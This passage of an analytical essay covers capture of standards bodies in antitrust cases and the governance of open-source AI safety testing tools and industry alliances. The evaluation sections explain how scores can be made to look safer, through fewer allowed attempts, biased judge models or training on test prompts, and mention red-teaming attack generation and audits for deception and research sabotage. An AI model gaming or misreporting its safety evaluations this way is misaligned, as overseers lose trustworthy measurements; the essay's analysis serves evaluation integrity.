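Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James had become chairman of the subcommittee that considered the complaint. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the "intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained reluctant to buy. ASME investigated in 1974 and cleared its officials without discovering James's part in the original question. His role became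 public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The Supreme Court rejected ASME's argument that it should be liable only if it had approved its volunteers' actions or they had meant to benefit it. Customers had believed the letter because it appeared to carry ASME's authority, so the Court held ASME liable for what its representatives did with that authority. If liability depended on approval, a standards body could protect itself by not finding out what its committees were doing. Three of the nine justices dissented, warning that treble damages could cripple a non-profit that had gained nothing from the scheme. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. The majority did not rule on good-faith interpretations that had reasonable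 safety grounds.

An open licence on the code would have done little for Hydrolevel, because the code's text already supported its case. The licence would have let Hydrolevel publish its own annotated edition, but customers wanted to know what ASME thought. An agreed public test would have been more useful, since Hydrolevel could have lowered the water in front of a customer and shown that the fuel stopped in time. Hardin could still have ruled that devices with a delay did not qualify for the test. An official reference design might have hurt Hydrolevel. If the design had no time delay, M&M could have presented the absence of a delay as a requirement. Ertl warned about the same confusion in software.

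### The vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which lists the approved types of conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. In the 1980s, hundreds of municipalities and all but six states used the code with few or no changes. An expert panel recommended adding plastic conduit to the list, which threatened the makers of steel conduit.

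*Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment* (Calkins, 1988) describes how Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, defeated the proposal to allow plastic conduit. Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited 230 people, paid for their NFPA memberships and arranged for them to attend the deciding meeting. Many knew little about the subject. The organisers directed their side by walkie-talkie, and plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted with the steel companies, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

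Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, sued and won $3.8 million before trebling. Allied Tube relied on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, under which companies don't break antitrust law by asking the government for laws that hurt their competitors. Allied Tube argued that lobbying the states separately would be largely futile because so many of them copied the code: "The road to Albany, Phoenix and Sacramento begins at the NFPA."

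The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1988, holding that the doctrine did not protect a company that had an economic interest in a product standard and exercised decision-making authority over it in a private association of market participants. The damages covered only the sales Indian Head lost when customers avoided its product because it lacked approval under the code, not losses caused by governments enacting the code. Two justices dissented. They argued that the majority's test, which depended on the "context and nature" of the lobbying, gave companies no workable guidance, and they feared that the ruling would threaten the work of the more than 400 private organisations that wrote model codes.

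States could already do much of what an open licence would have allowed, because they could change the code when they adopted it. Any state could have added plastic conduit, but most preferred to adopt the code almost as written. This is evidence against the idea that a right to modify a standard will correct a bad one. The plastic companies could have written their own code, but would then have had to persuade each state to enforce it. Better tests or reference designs would not have solved the problem either, because the expert panel had already accepted plastic and the vote overrode its recommendation.

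### The fire code and tank lining

Sessions Tank Liners repaired leaking underground tanks by cutting them open and coating the inside with epoxy. Lining a tank cost about as much as buying a new one, but customers avoided a long interruption to their business and the expense of digging up the old tank. Joor Manufacturing sold new steel tanks. Its president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for a subcommittee revising the Uniform Fire Code, which the Western Fire Chiefs Association published and many local governments adopted as law.

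According to the Ninth Circuit's *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* (1994), Robbins was assigned to review the rules on the depth and location of tanks. The existing code did not mention lining. Sessions was alarmed by Robbins's involvement and asked to explain its process to the subcommittee, which agreed to hear it at the final meeting. Beforehand, Robbins sent members a letter questioning the safety of lining. He also told them that lining would void a tank's certification from Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, and that the fire chiefs might be liable if they approved it.

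After the Sessions representatives had left, Robbins repeated these claims and proposed requiring owners to remove leaking tanks from the ground. The subcommittee agreed unanimously, although its members knew that Robbins sold replacement tanks. The committee above it approved the change with little or no discussion. Before the full association gave final approval, Robbins wrote to fire officials and customer groups about the proposed rule. Many officials began refusing permits for tank lining, and Sessions's business fell sharply.

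In *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Mfg., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held Joor liable, finding that Robbins had knowingly made false statements and that officials had relied on them when they refused permits. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed by two votes to one. It accepted that the claim about certification was false and the safety claims unfounded, but held that Joor was immune because all of Sessions's proven losses came from government decisions. Ruling otherwise would have required judges to work out why each official had refused a permit. The majority thought that voters and official procedures should hold public officials to account.

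Indian Head had won because it proved losses in places that still allowed its product, whereas Sessions had not shown that any customer turned it down where lining remained legal. Together, the two rulings can have the odd result that the victim of a captured standard recovers less the more faithfully governments enforce it. Suppose a rival dishonestly gets a code changed, and a company loses $2 million because customers lose confidence and $8 million because cities refuse permits. The company may be able to recover the $2 million, but the rival is immune from liability for the $8 million.

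Permission to copy the fire code would not have helped Sessions get permits. A public test of lined tanks might have helped more here than in the other two cases, because the ban depended on factual claims that an engineer could check. But Sessions would also have needed a chance to present the results after Robbins made his proposal and before the subcommittee voted.

### The powers a licence leaves with the standards body

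M&M, Allied Tube and Joor got what they wanted through powers that did not depend on stopping anyone from copying a code. A copyright licence cannot transfer those powers to outsiders.

| Power over the rule | Who used it | What an open licence would give outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and rewriting | Not at issue in these cases | Permission to publish the text or a variant |
| Interpretation | Hardin, for ASME | A chance to publish a rival reading with no official standing |
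| Voting | NFPA members and the fire code's committees | No vote |
| Making it law | States, cities and fire officials | A text they can propose to governments |

Automated tests leave less room for interpretation than a written boiler code, because the same program scores everyone by the same rule. But someone still has to rule on doubtful results and decide which version and settings count. A vendor's employee who answered such questions for a shared AI safety test would have much the same opportunity as Hardin.

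### Procedural defences against capture

Standards bodies usually try to prevent such abuses by balancing their membership. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior the Hydrolevel Case* (2011), an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, defends including people with commercial interests, provided that the committee balances the different interests and all members disclose theirs and act in good faith. This is sensible, because the people who know most about boilers or conduit often work for companies that sell them. A rule that delayed voting rights for new members, or capped each industry's votes, would have made Allied Tube's recruitment much less effective.

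In the tank case, the subcommittee knew about Robbins's interest and still voted for the proposal, so disclosure alone was not enough to prevent capture. Restricting the final votes to public officials was not enough either, because the officials accepted the work of a subcommittee that included industry representatives, even though they themselves had nothing to gain from a ban. The balance of interests therefore matters most in the small group that writes the first draft.

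Public notice gives opponents of a proposed change time to prepare. The fire chiefs published proposed changes in trade journals and held two further public meetings where anyone could object. If nobody objected, the committee recommended approval and the association usually agreed. This system works only if the affected companies read the notices and attend, which is easier for a large manufacturer than for a small repair business. Hydrolevel had no notice. If ASME had published each question and draft answer with the writers' names, Hydrolevel could have replied before M&M's salesmen used the letter.

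An appeal helps only if different people hear it. Hydrolevel's complaint went back to the subcommittee that had issued the interpretation, with James now in charge. A better system would have sent it to engineers with no connection to either company and required Hardin and James to disclose their part in the original letter.

Antitrust law gives standards bodies a financial reason to adopt such safeguards, since the Supreme Court criticised ASME for letting Hardin interpret the code "without any meaningful safeguards". Congress later reduced the legal risk through the 2004 Act that Vetter discusses. Under the Act, a body that notifies the government of its work and follows a consensus process pays only single damages. Courts must also weigh the benefits of its conduct against the harm to competition. The Act partly addresses the dissenters' fear of ruinous penalties and rewards bodies for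 running a fair process.

Antitrust suits are a poor way to settle ordinary disagreements about safety. Calkins describes two 1988 appeals in which courts gave trade associations considerable latitude over product specifications and found no restraint of competition. That latitude seems right, because every demanding safety standard excludes some products. But it means a company usually needs evidence of serious misconduct, and Hydrolevel obtained its evidence only after James testified before the Senate.

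### Access to rules that bind the public

These safeguards are of little use to people who cannot read the standard. Without the text, a small company cannot tell whether a competitor is misrepresenting the standard, and a researcher cannot show that a test misses a danger. Standards bodies often hold copyright in their texts and charge for copies, even when governments have made the texts part of the law. The need to read the standards is the best argument for openness in these disputes, and courts in Europe and the United States have largely accepted it.

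European Union authorities presume that a product complies with the relevant law if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one written at the European Commission's request. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that in 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four such standards related to toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

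The EU's highest court overturned that decision on 5 March 2024, and no further appeal is possible. *Public.Resource.Org* (CJEU, 2024) held that the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore required the Commission to disclose them. But the court did not abolish the copyright, as the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) points out. People gained a right to see the documents, but not a general right to publish altered versions. The ruling matters for AI because CEN and CENELEC also write the AI Act's standards.

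American courts have reached a similar result through fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. ASTM, a body that writes standards for materials and products, sued the non-profit Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the non-profit. The ruling covers non-commercial publication, according to *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, by the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group that supported open access in both this case and the UpCodes case.

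ASTM also sued UpCodes, a company that posts building codes online, for copyright and trademark infringement. It asked for an order making UpCodes remove ten standards while the case continued. On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, upheld a lower court's refusal to grant the order, even though UpCodes operates for profit. LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026) explains that three of the four fair-use factors favoured UpCodes and the fourth was inconclusive. The judges reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to describe the best current practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is.

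The ruling in ASTM v. UpCodes was preliminary. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court found that UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair-use defence. Copyright owners dispute the reasoning, and the Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court confused the company's stated mission with the purpose of its copying. This argument has some force, since an engineer may read the same text on ASTM's website or UpCodes' for the same reason. But the copyright owners' position would let a private body charge people to read laws they must obey.

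Free access lets a company check a rival's claim against the text, and lets journalists and researchers criticise a rule without paying for it. But the court rulings provide this access late. ASTM has updated nine of the ten standards in the UpCodes case, but UpCodes posts only the older versions that governments have made law. People who want to influence the next version need the current text and the drafts while the committee is still working. The European case took more than five years to establish a right to read four documents. A standards body that chose an open licence at the start could avoid this delay and let outsiders publish corrected versions.

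Even immediate access would not have given Indian Head's supporters five more votes or sent Hydrolevel's complaint to an impartial committee. Such access could also reduce the income of a body that depends on sales of its standards. That body might then rely more on fees from large companies, which could gain influence over its work. The size of this risk is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) reports that the judges expected only a limited effect on ASTM's market.

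## Open-source tools for testing AI safety

T. R. Hardin could harm Hydrolevel because he interpreted a code that other people had written. In automated AI safety tests, a program or another AI model does much of the interpreting when it decides whether an answer was dangerous. Two popular tools for such tests, Inspect and Promptfoo, both have the MIT licence. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, while Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, which sells the kind of model that Promptfoo tests.

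### How Inspect produces a score

In UK AISI's *Inspect*, a test has three parts. A dataset supplies the questions, usually each with a target, which is an ideal answer or guidance for grading. A solver gets an answer from the model, either with a single request or by letting the model use tools over many turns. A scorer grades the answer, and Inspect combines the grades into a result such as the percentage correct.

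One sample dataset includes a question about how to store passwords securely, with a target answer that lists certain hashing methods. A good answer might use different words, so the scorer uses an AI model to judge whether the answer matches the target. By default, the model under test grades its own answers. Two laboratories testing different models with this default therefore use different judges, and their scores are not strictly comparable. Users can choose another judge with one setting, and the documentation includes an example in which a Google model grades an OpenAI one.

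All three parts involve judgements about safety. Whoever writes the dataset decides which dangers to test for, and the scorer sets the line between safe and unsafe answers. The solver matters a great deal in tests of dangerous abilities. In another of Inspect's examples, a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The scorer only checks whether the text appears in the answer, which leaves little room for dispute. But the solver limits the model to three attempts and 30 messages, which can affect whether it succeeds.

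Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of single attempts, and that each attempt is independent. With three attempts, its chance of success is

*1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 65.7%*

A company that wanted its model to look harmless could use the same dataset and scorer, allow only one attempt, and report 30%. Inspect also leaves the most important judgement to its users, who must decide what score makes a model too dangerous to release.

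### Who maintains Inspect

UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists the institute as author and MIT as the licence. JJ Allaire created Inspect and led its development at the institute, which released it in May 2024. Allaire is now a founder at Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops Inspect jointly with the institute.

The main repository belongs to a UK government account on GitHub, so the government can decide who may accept changes. A few people do most of the work. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, using figures from August 2025, counts 1,613 proposed changes from 155 accounts. Three accounts, two of them in Allaire's name, made 1,000 of these, or 62%. AISI says more than 240 people have now contributed, but that figure counts everyone equally, even someone who only fixed a typing error.

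The right to publish new versions of a package is separate from the right to change its repository. Most users install Inspect from PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Allaire's account there appears on 15 packages, including Inspect and several related tools, and Ecosyste.ms lists only two maintainers for Inspect. Users therefore have to trust a very small group, although a non-profit that sells no models has little to gain from lenient scoring.

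Other testing organisations have accepted this dependence. METR, which measures what AI models can do, built its own tool, *Vivaria*, but now recommends Inspect for new projects. It has also built an open-source platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. When Apollo Research switched to Inspect, it listed "less control over high-level decisions" among the drawbacks. Its own framework had put more emphasis on type safety (automatic checks that code handles the right kinds of data). Apollo went ahead because the Inspect team answered questions quickly, took its objections seriously and seemed likely to maintain the software for at least a few years. Those reasons would no longer hold if the people on that team left.

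UK AISI has also used its position as a customer to spread Inspect. Its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires developers who submit tests under it to build them in Inspect.

### If the government withdrew

Inspect is popular, but the institute's future is less certain. Founders Pledge warns in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that political support for the UK's AI safety institutions has weakened and that the government could dismantle them quickly. Founders Pledge was explaining a grant to defend those institutions, so it had reason to stress the danger.

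A 2025 funding cut to Inspect Evals gives some idea of what a withdrawal could do. Inspect Evals is a separate collection of ready-made tests, which the non-profit Arcadia Impact then managed under contract to the institute. Arcadia had asked to expand from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but got 1.2 because of budget limits and a new tax requirement. It estimated that answering most bug reports and proposed changes promptly would take at least 68 hours of engineering time, and expected to have fewer than 45.

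The MIT licence kept the tests available, but somebody still had to repair them. Staff at the UK and US government institutes had already complained of faults, some of which gave no warning. A test could also start working differently when software it relied on changed, so a neglected safety standard can change without anyone deciding to change it. Arcadia asked for $50,000 to cover the gap and raised it from individual grantmakers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over.

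Generality Labs now maintains Inspect Evals, and outsiders have fewer ways to contribute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how the maintainers were recruiting volunteers in five-week groups to add published tests. By May 2026 they had stopped accepting code for new tests. Authors now keep tests in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals links to an exact version of each one it lists. This protects authors from unwanted changes to their scoring rules, but the maintainers still control the list.

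Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to tests from major AI laboratories, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations. It generally excludes an individual's test if nobody else has published or adopted it. A small team needs a filter like this to keep out poor work, but it favours OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose own models are being tested, over unknown critics.

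Inspect would probably survive a government withdrawal. Meridian already shares the work, and Allaire's access to the package might let the team continue without asking users to install something new. METR also has engineers who know the code, whereas OpenTofu's developers had no such experience when they forked Terraform. The main difficulty would be money, because Inspect changes quickly. The team published ten versions in September 2026.

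One AI company could gain influence more gradually by supplying most of the code, which the MIT licence does not limit. The company might assign ten engineers to Inspect, who would work first on features their employer needed. The government and Meridian could still refuse a change, but they would find that harder once they relied on those engineers to fix the software. The company could then get its way by threatening to reassign its staff, without changing the licence. Publishing each employer's share of accepted changes would give users some warning, as would a rule that people from several organisations must be able to approve changes and issue releases.

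### Promptfoo after OpenAI's purchase

Promptfoo is a tool for testing applications built on AI models. It can compare models on ordinary tasks and do red-teaming, which means attacking an application to find its weaknesses, for example by trying to make a customer-service chatbot reveal private data. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that use AI agents. By April, Promptfoo described itself as part of OpenAI, and the tool still had the MIT licence.

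OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source Promptfoo project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, also promised that it would keep working with any AI model and support "a diverse range of providers". The announcements set no period for these promises and no penalty for breaking them. Redis broke a similar promise about its BSD licence, and the MIT licence would not stop OpenAI from doing the same with later versions of Promptfoo.

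It is hard to say how many people the purchase affects. Webster and D'Angelo reported that more than 350,000 developers had ever used Promptfoo, that 130,000 were active each month, and that its users included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or at least 125 of the largest US companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gives more than 125,000 developers and 30-plus Fortune 500 companies. The lower developer figure may be a monthly count. The difference in company figures is harder to explain, unless one covers only paying customers. Neither figure counts the companies that use Promptfoo's results to satisfy a customer or regulator, which would make it hard to stop using it.

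In May 2025, Promptfoo said that its whole tool "runs 100% locally", meaning on the user's own computer, but by April 2026 it said this only of "LLM evals", its ordinary tests of language models. Sacra, an investment research firm, likewise says that the core evaluation functions run locally. Even when the tool runs locally, anyone testing a model on another company's servers has to send the questions there.

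Red-teaming depends more on Promptfoo's own servers. The software needs hostile requests to send, and many commercial models refuse to write them. Before the purchase, Promptfoo's documentation described a remote service that wrote some of these requests. Users could switch it off, but certain attacks then stopped working. The company running such a service can change the attacks without changing any public code, and the MIT licence doesn't give anyone else the right to use the service.

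OpenAI has kept its main promises so far. AppSec Santa, a website that reviews security tools, lists updates that added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The repository recorded 8,187 changes in April, and a user's copy from August had about 500 more. AppSec Santa also counts 2,663 forks on GitHub, but most are personal copies. No independent fork is known to have become a serious rival, and users have had little reason to pay for one while the original remains open and works with competing models.

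On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said it was closing its own testing product, OpenAI Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. This will bring Promptfoo more users, but it may also make those users less dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI Evals kept tests on OpenAI's platform, whereas Promptfoo users can store tests with their own code and run them on other companies' models. OpenAI warns users who switch to check any scoring method they recreate, because the two systems may give different scores.

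### Testing for bias

OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it owns Promptfoo, a tool that customers use to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. Promptfoo lists Anthropic among its users. The conflict is a reason to look for bias, but nothing published so far shows that Promptfoo favours OpenAI's models.

TinyFish, a company that criticized OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo in a newsletter, said that the default red-team grader already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. If so, Promptfoo's founders chose that grader while they were still independent, so the choice is not evidence that OpenAI interfered. But OpenAI would now control both the tool and the model that grades its results by default. TinyFish also noted that OpenAI had announced no formal separation between the open-source project and its commercial product.

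Researchers could test the judge by comparing it with people who don't know which model wrote each answer. Let *g* be the percentage of answers the judge passes and *h* the percentage people pass, with *O* for OpenAI's model and *R* for a rival's. The judge's extra generosity towards OpenAI is

*b = (g_O − h_O) − (g_R − h_R)*

To take invented figures, suppose people pass 80% of OpenAI's answers and 90% of the rival's, while the judge passes 86% and 91%. Then *b* is 6 − 1, or five percentage points. The rival still ranks first, so the ranking alone would give no reason to suspect bias. If OpenAI's model ranked first, that would not prove bias, because it might really be safer. A large positive *b* would be evidence of bias, but not that anyone intended it.

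The open licence helps people detect bias in the judges, since anyone can run the public scoring code on the same saved answers with several judges. Bias in the attacks is harder to detect. If a remote service writes new attacks for each run, one model may face harder attacks than another. Researchers can avoid this by saving the attacks from one run and using them on every model.

### Tools with other owners

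In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a testing tool that looks for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please). In May 2026, while OpenAI was taking over Promptfoo, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the tool would be independent of any AI laboratory and people would see its results as neutral. According to SourceForge, Petri has had the MIT licence under both Anthropic and Meridian Labs.

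To use Petri, a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. As Anthropic explains, an "auditor" model then plans and holds a conversation with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript on several kinds of behaviour. Users choose all three models, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*. Its example uses Anthropic's Claude as auditor, and many users may copy the example.

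Meridian's ownership makes it harder for Anthropic to adjust Petri in its favour, but does not undo Anthropic's original choices about what to test. Anthropic still uses Petri to assess new Claude models, and the UK institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. If another company thinks Anthropic's idea of bad behaviour is unfair, it can write its own scoring instructions, but its results will no longer be comparable with those that Anthropic and the institute publish.

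NVIDIA owns garak, which sends a model many known kinds of attack and uses programs called detectors to identify which attacks worked. Microsoft owns PyRIT, a toolkit that its red team uses to automate attacks. Outside contributors to garak certify that they have the right to submit their code, whereas contributors to PyRIT sign an agreement that gives Microsoft broader rights. This difference matters little because both tools have permissive licences.

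MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs AILuminate. This benchmark measures how often a model gives unsafe answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. The software that runs it is open, but MLCommons keeps the official test prompts secret.

| Tool | Licence on the code | Owner or lead developer | What judges the answers | What a fork might lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
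| Inspect | MIT | UK AI Security Institute, with Meridian Labs | Fixed rules or a judge model | The present maintainers and the institute's backing |
| Promptfoo | MIT | OpenAI | Fixed rules or a judge model | The remote attack service and the name |
| Petri | MIT | Meridian Labs, previously Anthropic | A judge model | Meridian's maintainers |
| garak | Apache 2.0 | NVIDIA | Detectors | NVIDIA's programmers |
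| PyRIT | MIT | Microsoft | Fixed rules or a judge model | Microsoft's red-team staff |
| AILuminate | Apache 2.0 for the test software | MLCommons | MLCommons' chosen evaluator models | The secret prompts and official grades |

### Secret test prompts

MLCommons has a good reason for secrecy. If a company trains its model on the test prompts, the model can learn to answer those prompts safely without becoming safer in general. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of new prompts but none to prompts it has seen in training. If *q* is the share of the test it has seen and *u* is its unsafe rate on new prompts, the test will report

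*(1 − q) × u*

Suppose a model responds unsafely to 4% of prompts it hasn't seen. If it has seen three-quarters of a test's prompts in training and learned to answer those safely, it will fail only 1% of the test and look four times as safe as it is. This can happen even if the company didn't cheat, because training data taken from the web can include published tests.

But an open software licence cannot share the power of whoever holds the secret prompts. It gives rights to people who receive a copy, and almost nobody receives a copy of the prompts. Outsiders can fork the program and write new prompts, but that makes a different test with different grades. They cannot check whether the official prompts happen to target one company's weaknesses, or whether a favoured company has seen them. MLCommons can also decide which models to test and when. Apache met a similar obstacle with Java's test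 kit, though the disputed terms in that case did not make the test more accurate.

MLCommons reduces the problem by releasing practice prompts, because a model's scores on them can be compared with its scores on the secret prompts. If one model does much better on the practice prompts, its developer has probably trained it on them. If nearly every model does, the secret prompts are probably harder, and MLCommons should explain why. The comparison can't detect a company that has seen the secret prompts and whose model does well on both sets.

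Other safeguards would cover more of the risk. An organisation could publish each set of prompts after retiring it, so that critics could check it for unfairness. Before testing began, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole set. Anyone could later recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had swapped the prompts. Independent auditors could read the current set in confidence. The organisation also needs each AI company to promise not to store the prompts, because testing a hosted model requires sending them to the company's servers.

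### What a different licence would change

If Inspect, Promptfoo, Petri and PyRIT all moved from MIT to Apache 2.0, their users would get an express patent licence from contributors. This would be useful, especially for Promptfoo and PyRIT, whose owners are large companies that might hold relevant patents. But OpenAI would still run any remote service for Promptfoo, and the same small group would still publish Inspect.

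The parts differ more in how hard they are to replace than in their licences. METR or another capable organisation could take over Inspect's code if it had the money. Replacing Promptfoo's remote attacks would take specialist work, but users could compare the new attacks with saved examples of the old ones. Nobody outside MLCommons can reproduce AILuminate's secret prompts.

Replacing a judge model makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. A user of Inspect or Petri can change the judge with one setting, but then cannot tell whether a score changed because the tested model improved or because the new judge is more lenient. The same problem arises if the judge's owner updates it or stops selling access to it. A project can largely avoid this by choosing a judge whose weights anyone may download and keep, and by publishing the exact version and instructions it used. For a test that must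 give comparable results for years, choosing such a judge would help more than switching from the MIT license to Apache 2.0.

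## Industry bodies that write AI safety specifications

NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI each own a tool for testing AI safety, and each belongs to an industry body that writes shared AI specifications. NVIDIA founded the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, and Microsoft is a member. Microsoft and OpenAI, which owns the testing tool Promptfoo, also belong to the Appia Foundation, whose members write the criteria for assessing AI systems, including their own.

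### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance develops open tools for defending computer systems and for controlling AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions such as editing files or running other software. NVIDIA launched it on 27 July 2026 with Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and many cloud, security and AI companies, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

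NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* explains the alliance's launch by citing a recent attack on Hugging Face. Closed AI tools could not tell defenders from attackers, so they blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a model that anyone may download, on its own computers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the attack. NVIDIA concluded that defenders need models they can inspect, change and run themselves. The example supports that conclusion, but NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in it because it sells the chips that organisations need to run their own models.

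OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the Alliance. According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined because he was concerned that people could turn downloadable models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety tests for all AI models. In its launch post, by contrast, NVIDIA asked governments not to impose blanket restrictions on the most advanced open models. The Alliance therefore campaigns for a policy as well as developing tools, and it lacks two leading companies that might have challenged its views on open models.

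Cybersecurity Dive put the Alliance at more than 100 member organisations in early August, and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported more than 120 on 11 August. NVIDIA listed 122 on 25 October, including Amazon, Mozilla and EleutherAI. It described all of them as "inaugural partners", so the label doesn't show which had joined by the first day.

Each company mostly brings its own code. NVIDIA contributed NOOA, an Apache-licensed framework meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit. Microsoft's MDASH uses several agents to find software bugs and prove that attackers could exploit them. Hugging Face had offered Safetensors, a safe file format for AI models, to a different body, the PyTorch Foundation. Listing a project does not give the Alliance control of it, but the Alliance's recommendation could help one member's tool become the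 de facto standard.

At the launch, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, criticised the new body for having no charter or board and depending on one sponsor. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes its own security frameworks, so it had some interest in finding fault with a newcomer, but others had similar worries. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the group, and noted that the editor Alan Shimel had called for a neutral home soon after the launch.

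### What the Linux Foundation took over

NVIDIA handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after the launch. The Linux Foundation (2026) publicised the move again in a press release on 14 September.

The clearest change concerns the group's name. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, now carries the Linux Foundation's copyright notice and links to its trademark rules, and new members enrol through the foundation. If the foundation holds the name, NVIDIA can no longer stop a project it dislikes from using it. In the dispute over Istio, IBM and Microsoft cared a great deal about who controlled the project's name.

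The home page does not describe a charter, board or voting rules, which leaves the rest of the critics' objection unanswered. A small security company deciding whether to join would want to know whether its vote counts as much as NVIDIA's, and who can reject a specification. "Neutral governance" could mean one vote per member or a board where the largest sponsors hold most seats.

The move did not change who writes the code either. NVIDIA's engineers still know NOOA best, and Microsoft's know MDASH best. Vaughan-Nichols expects companies to contribute more readily now that the Alliance no longer looks like an NVIDIA project. This is plausible, since OpenTofu and Valkey attracted contributors from a wider range of employers than OpenSearch did under Amazon. But NVIDIA's share of the work will fall only if other companies assign engineers to it.

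### Shared lessons from secret incidents

The Alliance's main proposal for a shared standard is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting security incidents that involve AI. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft, and on 4 August the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments.

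SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, much as a NASA programme does for aviation. Members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours. They would also preserve evidence, including the instructions given to the model, the tools it used and the versions of its safeguards. Analysts would look for recurring failures and use them to develop recommendations, some as reusable tests. If agents had repeatedly broken into real systems by accident, for example, SAFE might recommend blocking their network access by default and stopping them automatically when it was unclear what they were allowed to do.

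Confidentiality should encourage companies to report embarrassing mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how SAFE arrived at a recommendation. Suppose one company's agents cause 20 incidents and it reports them all, while a rival's agents cause 40 and it reports only five. The first company accounts for a third of the incidents but 80% of the reports. SAFE might then write its tests around the more honest company's weaknesses and miss the most common failures. Anyone could copy and change the published tests, but only people with access to the confidential reports could look for this kind of error, and even they would not see the 35 unreported incidents.

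The draft recommends independent governance, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. It proposes that members include independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, customers and government bodies. Their membership would be a stronger safeguard than any licence on the tests if they can see the reports and vote on the recommendations. SAFE could also publish how many reports each recommendation is based on and how many companies they came from, so that outsiders could notice when one company's experience had shaped a rule for everyone.

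### Whether a foundation dispersed control of MCP

Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation nine months before NVIDIA gave up the Alliance. MCP is a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as a company's calendar or customer records. It is mainly an interoperability standard, though its authorisation rules affect what an agent can access.

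Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced on 9 December that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation is a directed fund within the Linux Foundation, which means it pools members' money for particular projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. According to the announcement, the fund's board decides how to spend the money and which projects to admit, but each project keeps control of its technical direction. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* adds that MCP's governance would stay the same.

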